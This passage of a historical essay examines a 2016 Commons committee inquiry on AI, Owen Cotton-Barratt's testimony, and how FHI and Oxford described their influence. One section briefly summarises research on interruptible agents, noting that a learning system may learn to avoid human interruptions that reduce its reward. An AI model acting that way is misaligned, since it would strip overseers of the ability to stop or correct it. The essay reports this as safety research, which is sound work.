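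Cotton-Barratt's other suggestion, at Q72, applied to AI in general. He said the right amount of autonomy depended partly on what was safe at the time. Driverless cars, for instance, were becoming reasonable to allow but would not have been ten years earlier. The right amount also depended on how much people wanted to hand over to far more capable systems. He thought a reasonable principle was that machines could decide small things alone but should "meaningfully consult a human" about larger plans.

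Someone still has to decide which plans are large. Suppose a system draws up a thousand plans a day and an official has time to read twenty. If the system picks the twenty, the official's control is limited by how well the system identifies the plans that matter. The official must also be able to understand the plans, and the committee asked several questions about whether that was possible.

### Opaque systems and the case for starting early

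Stringer asked at Q63 how anyone could check that a machine able to learn and change was still doing what its makers intended. Cotton-Barratt called for more research on this. He said that people understood how a system like AlphaGo learned, but not how it thought about Go. He attributed part of this to an earlier witness, but the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee later quoted that part as his own reflection.

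When Stringer pressed him on accountability at Q64, he said that transparency varies in two ways. A system may be transparent to its programmers, to its users, or to any member of the public who cares to look. The understanding it allows can also be coarse, such as knowing that a program has learned from past games, or fine, such as knowing why it chose a particular move. The finer the understanding, the more confidence people could have in the system.

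Stringer then asked whether a machine's use in surgery would be limited if a patient could not find out why it had made a decision. "It could," said Cotton-Barratt. Stringer called this a political answer. Cotton-Barratt then said that people might accept an opaque system if the statistics showed that it was safer than the alternative, but that they would be giving something up, and perhaps nobody should be happy about that. He added that better tools for explaining decisions would reduce the need for this compromise.

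At Q67 Blackwood suggested that people might trust a separate process that checked whether a system would do what it was supposed to do, even though few of them would ever understand the algorithms. Cotton-Barratt regarded this as another kind of transparency, and described two approaches to research on it. Researchers could work out in general what properties an automated system would need, or they could try to add such checks to the machine-learning systems that companies were building. He thought there was a little work of the first kind, with room for a lot more, but did not know how much there was of the second.

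Some work of the second kind appeared within weeks. The committee's report mentions a June 2016 project by DeepMind and Oxford academics on a "kill switch", code that would let people interrupt a system repeatedly without it learning to avoid the interruptions. That month, researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published a paper on engineering AI systems to operate safely and reliably.

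Blackwood next asked (Q68) whether there was so little research because it was too early or because too few people were doing it. Cotton-Barratt said it was mostly the latter, but conceded that for most technologies it would be too early, because research gets easier as a technology gets closer and there are working examples to study. He said AI was an exception only because its effects might be so extreme that it was worth trying to design ahead.

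This is candid, but the argument has a gap. High stakes are a reason to do a lot of safety research, but the stakes will be just as high in twenty years, when the research will be easier. The case for starting now also needs the premise that there may not be enough time later. Cotton-Barratt supplied something like it at Q82, when he said that the more questions people resolved before they had to have answers, the more they could check that the solutions were robust. The survey figures help too, because a 10% chance of human-level AI within the 2020s is a 10% chance of having at most 14 years for the work.

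At Q73, the Conservative MP Chris Green said that people would want a system's values to match their own moral codes, and asked how anyone would design that. Cotton-Barratt replied that many of those concerned about AI's long-term effects worked on this question, known as value alignment. Once people can no longer understand and monitor everything a powerful system does, they need some other assurance that its actions will serve their interests. Researchers were still drawing up agendas and breaking the problem into smaller questions. He later told Blackwood that reasonable people disagreed about whether alignment would be easy or hard, and that the government should not just assume it would be easy. Too little was known in 2016 to support a much stronger claim.

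### The question about an ethics council

Towards the end the questions turned to privacy and regulation. The press had just reported that Google had access to patient data from the Royal Free, a London hospital. At Q78 Cotton-Barratt said he was not sure whether that case involved any AI, but that better software could extract more private information from the same data. At Q80 the Conservative MP Matt Warman asked who should write the rules on keeping such data private. Cotton-Barratt said that industry, the health service and the public would all need to be content with the rules, but that he did not know the best way to produce them.

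Warman then said at Q81 that the government was going to set up a council for data-science ethics, and asked whether the country also needed one for AI ethics. Cotton-Barratt answered that data science used many of the same algorithms as AI, so data-science ethics might be "about the right level of foundation for it now". He added that the question might need another look in a few years if AI became more sophisticated.

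Cotton-Barratt's answer to Warman appears to conflict with the joint submission, in which his institute and his project had both asked for a commission. The two positions can be reconciled, since Warman was asking about problems like patient privacy, which a data council could handle, while a Warnock-style commission could have examined larger and more distant questions. A council that gives continuing advice also differs from an inquiry. But Cotton-Barratt drew neither distinction, and an MP who had not read the submission could easily have concluded that FHI saw no need for a new body yet. His reason, that today's AI resembles data science, also conflicted with his own advice at Q57 and Q68, because it is a good argument for a shared council only if nobody needs to prepare for future AI.

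Cotton-Barratt had one more chance to mention a commission at Q82, when Blackwood asked both witnesses what the government or other bodies could do to prepare society. He instead repeated that new rules should allow for more capable systems, and asked for support for research on AI's eventual effects, either in universities or through the government's own studies.

Jennings, the sceptic about general AI, was the witness who recommended Warnock's example that day. At Q7 he had told the committee that her inquiry and the fertility regulator that followed it were a good model, unlike the handling of genetically modified crops, where nobody had engaged the public early enough. He said general AI might be for the distant future, but the public conversation needed to start now.

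In his supplementary evidence, Cotton-Barratt was more specific about who should take part, recommending a broad "community of interest" of AI researchers, social scientists, ethicists, and representatives of industry and ministries. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee cited this evidence when discussing who should help design the governance of AI.

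## What the committee recommended and what the government did

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published its report on 12 October 2016. Blackwood had left the chair in July, so Tania Mathias presented it as interim chair. Wired-GOV's *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot* (2016) reproduces the press notice, in which Mathias said that AI had "some way to go" before it matched the robots of *Star Wars*, and that current machines did narrow tasks such as voice recognition. The committee took much the same view in the report and used FHI's evidence mainly to discuss present-day problems and who should deal with them.

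### FHI's evidence in the report

The committee cited FHI or the Global Priorities Project in six paragraphs of its chapter on ethical and legal issues. It drew on the project's submission to describe AlphaGo's odd move (paragraph 43), and named Cotton-Barratt among several witnesses who wanted "meaningful transparency" in how machines reach decisions (paragraph 45). Another of these witnesses, the roboticist Alan Winfield, wanted investigators to be able to inspect the logic behind a decision that turned out disastrously wrong. On health data (paragraph 51), the committee quoted Cotton-Barratt's view that AI could make doctors' judgements more consistent and lighten their workload, with some loss of patients' privacy. Dave Coplin of Microsoft made similar points about transparency and privacy, so the committee would probably have written much the same without FHI.

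FHI's evidence mattered more in paragraph 65, where the committee discussed how Britain should develop rules for AI. The committee repeated Cotton-Barratt's claim that the country had the "intellectual leadership" in this research, with FHI and its Cambridge sister institute as the examples. It then cited their joint submission's call for a Warnock-style commission. In paragraph 66 it added Cotton-Barratt's list of who should take part, from AI researchers to ministries.

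In paragraph 42, the committee also described a "kill switch", which it attributed to DeepMind and Oxford academics without naming FHI. The idea came from *Safely interruptible agents*, a 2016 paper by DeepMind's Laurent Orseau and FHI's Stuart Armstrong. A machine that learns by trial and error may learn to avoid human interruptions if they reduce its reward. Orseau and Armstrong worked out how to design certain learning systems so that interruptions would not change what the systems learned.

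The committee's source for this was a BBC news story from 8 June. Two weeks earlier, MPs had asked Cotton-Barratt how anyone could keep control of machines that learn, and he had not mentioned his colleague's paper. The paper would have given them the kind of concrete example his evidence lacked.

The committee gave FHI's long-term concerns much less space. In its introduction, it noted a continuing debate about whether general AI was possible and when it might arrive. It quoted a warning from Stephen Hawking and others that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction might be "our worst mistake ever". But it left out the predicted dates from the survey that Cotton-Barratt had reported at the hearing.

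The chapter on ethics omits value alignment and Cotton-Barratt's main advice to legislators, which was to write rules with far more capable machines in mind. The committee relied on Moyes for its discussion of autonomous weapons and left out Cotton-Barratt's "bright line". Cotton-Barratt had also asked for government support for research on AI's eventual effects, but the committee did not include this among the recommendations in the report's summary.

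### A standing commission

The committee concluded that it was too soon for "sector-wide regulations", but that close scrutiny of AI's ethical, legal and social effects should begin at once (paragraph 71). Among its witnesses, the trade body techUK had warned that too much regulation could stifle the industry, while the funding agency Innovate UK had reported that researchers and companies wanted a legal and ethical framework to plan around. A permanent advisory body was a convenient compromise because it could start work without imposing rules.

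The committee therefore recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence, based at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science (paragraph 73). The commission would draw up principles for developing and using AI, and advise the government on "any regulation required on limits to its progression". Its members would include lawyers, social scientists, philosophers, scientists and engineers, and people from industry, campaign groups and the public (paragraph 74). The committee also wanted a wide programme of public dialogue.

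The commission was to examine "recent and potential developments", which could include human-level AI, but it was not required to look that far ahead. Price had warned that urgent matters would crowd out distant ones, and the committee had just listed several urgent ones: verification, transparency, bias, accountability, privacy and safety (paragraph 72).

### Who deserves the credit

The report's wording is the best evidence that FHI influenced the recommendation. In paragraph 72 the committee called Britain "world-leading" in considering the implications of AI, and well placed to offer "global intellectual leadership". Cotton-Barratt had used both "world-leading" and "intellectual leadership" in a single answer to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee in May (Q56). In its summary the committee argued that Britain needed a coordinated approach to harness this expertise, reasoning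 close to that of the joint submission. FHI and its partners probably supplied part of the case for a commission.

Future Advocacy had also asked for a Warnock-style body, and Jennings had praised Warnock's example at the hearing. Nesta, a British innovation charity, had an earlier and more developed proposal. Its chief executive, Geoff Mulgan, called for a Machine Intelligence Commission in a talk at the Turing Institute in February 2016, a month before the inquiry opened. He wanted new institutions able to "interrogate, inspect and influence" technology as it developed, and he too drew lessons from the regulation of human fertilisation.

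The committee compared the powers of Mulgan's commission to those of the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, a permanent advisory body that the government had since abolished. It also quoted his complaint that working out what needed doing was "currently no-one's job", which sums up why the committee wanted a new body.

The committee also had a precedent of its own, the Council of Data Ethics it had recommended in an earlier report, *The big data dilemma*. The government had agreed and was already setting the council up inside the Turing Institute. The committee wanted the AI commission to work closely with the council, which probably explains why it chose the same host.

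The committee proposed a permanent commission, which made it more like Mulgan's than Warnock's. FHI was one of several contributors to the idea, and the committee might well have recommended something similar without FHI's contribution.

### How FHI and Oxford described their part

In its review of 2016, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) wrote that the committee referred to Cotton-Barratt's oral evidence and cited the Global Priorities Project's written submission as part of its recommendation. This is nearly right, as the committee cited both in the discussion leading up to the recommendation, but the submission came from four organisations. FHI did not mention that others had made similar proposals, so a reader could easily overestimate its part in the recommendation.

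The University of Oxford made a stronger claim in its case study for the 2021 research assessment, writing that Cotton-Barratt's testimony "informed" the recommendation for a standing commission. That wording is defensible because it is vague and the committee did quote him before reaching its conclusion. But his testimony was the weaker part of FHI's case, since he had told Warman that a data-science council might be enough for now. The request for a commission was in the joint written submission, which Oxford did not mention in making this claim.

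Oxford also misdated the testimony to 24 March 2016, two days after the inquiry opened. The hearing was on 24 May. Anyone who checked the transcript would have caught the error, though it does not change the substance of the claim.

The case study's larger weakness is its link to research. Such case studies are meant to show that a university's research had effects outside academia, and Oxford listed six works as the research behind its claims. Cotton-Barratt wrote none of them. Only one, *Superintelligence*, had been published by the hearing, and he did not mention it. Bostrom's ideas surely shaped the institute that sent Cotton-Barratt, but the case study contains no evidence that they influenced the committee's recommendation.

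### The government's answer

The Turing Institute wrote to the committee on 21 October 2016, nine days after the report came out. Tech Monitor reported that the institute welcomed the report and offered to take a leading role. An offer from the proposed host did not commit the government to anything, though Tech Monitor called it a big step towards an AI ethics board.

In a letter of 30 November from 10 Downing Street (2016), Theresa May thanked advisers who had sent her their own report on robotics and AI, and summed up the committee's report in a sentence. She mentioned the case for a government strategy and the importance of scientific and technical skills, but not the commission.

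The government formally responded on 16 January 2017, according to UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry*, about five weeks after the usual two-month deadline. FHI wrote in its annual review that the government had that month "announced its intention to create this standing commission". If so, the government had accepted the committee's main request on AI ethics, and FHI could claim a small part in a change of policy. The exact wording of the response would show whether FHI's account is right, but FHI did not quote it.

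Other reactions from the same week make the claim doubtful. The Royal Society (2017) and the British Academy (2017) issued the same statement from Ottoline Leyser and Genevra Richardson, who co-chaired the two academies' project on data governance. They welcomed the government's "signal that it will draw on expertise" to find the best principles and regulation for AI, but did not mention a commission.

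On the day the committee's report came out, the Royal Society (2016) replied that the academies were already reviewing how Britain should govern data and machine learning, and that it hoped the results would help the government with AI. A promise to create a permanent commission on overlapping questions would have affected that work directly, so the academies had every reason to notice one. FHI's claim is therefore unconfirmed and probably too strong. The government may have welcomed the aim of expert advice while leaving open who would give it.

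*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces British AI regulation from the committee's report onwards. Its account of 2016 to 2019 includes no standing commission at the Turing Institute, so it does not support FHI's claim either.

### The bodies that came later

The government came closest to creating the committee's proposed commission in 2018, when it set up the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to promote the responsible use of AI by companies and public bodies. The Centre resembled the proposed commission in giving continuing advice on the ethics of a new technology, but it belonged to the government rather than the Turing Institute. In June 2018 the government expected it to work with a new Office for Artificial Intelligence and an AI Council on "data trusts", arrangements for sharing data safely and ethically.

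Documents link FHI's evidence to the committee's report, but not the report to the Centre's creation. Ritchie and colleagues describe the Centre's creation against a background of growing concern about the harms of social media and algorithms. By then ministers also had plenty of other advice. In a Lords debate in November 2018, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report)* (2018), a minister listed an independent review by Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti, the government's industrial strategy and a report from a Lords committee on AI.

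That Lords committee had taken evidence from Bostrom in October 2017 but was no more receptive to his main concern. It wrote in April 2018 that many hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality", and that the real risks were more mundane than superintelligent machines. In its case study, Oxford nevertheless links two of the committee's recommendations to Bostrom's testimony and FHI's written evidence. One was that applicants for AI research grants should show they understood how others might misuse their work, which fits FHI's interests. The other was more funding for PhD places, which almost any university computer-science department would have supported.

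The government did not set up a body devoted to the dangers of the most advanced AI until 2023, when it founded the AI Safety Institute and hosted an international summit at Bletchley Park. Ritchie and colleagues attribute the change to the arrival of ChatGPT in late 2022, which made many people doubt that the existing light-touch approach was enough, though they mention *Superintelligence* among the early warnings about AI. They work for the Centre for the Governance of AI, which began inside FHI, so they had no obvious motive to play down the institute's influence.

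Cotton-Barratt had suggested in 2016 that the government might study AI's eventual effects itself, and the new institute came closer to that than an ethics commission would have. But it came seven years and several prime ministers later, and the resemblance does not show that anyone in government remembered his answer. In February 2025 the government renamed the body the AI Security Institute. It was to concentrate on threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons and leave bias, one of the committee's chief worries in 2016, to others.
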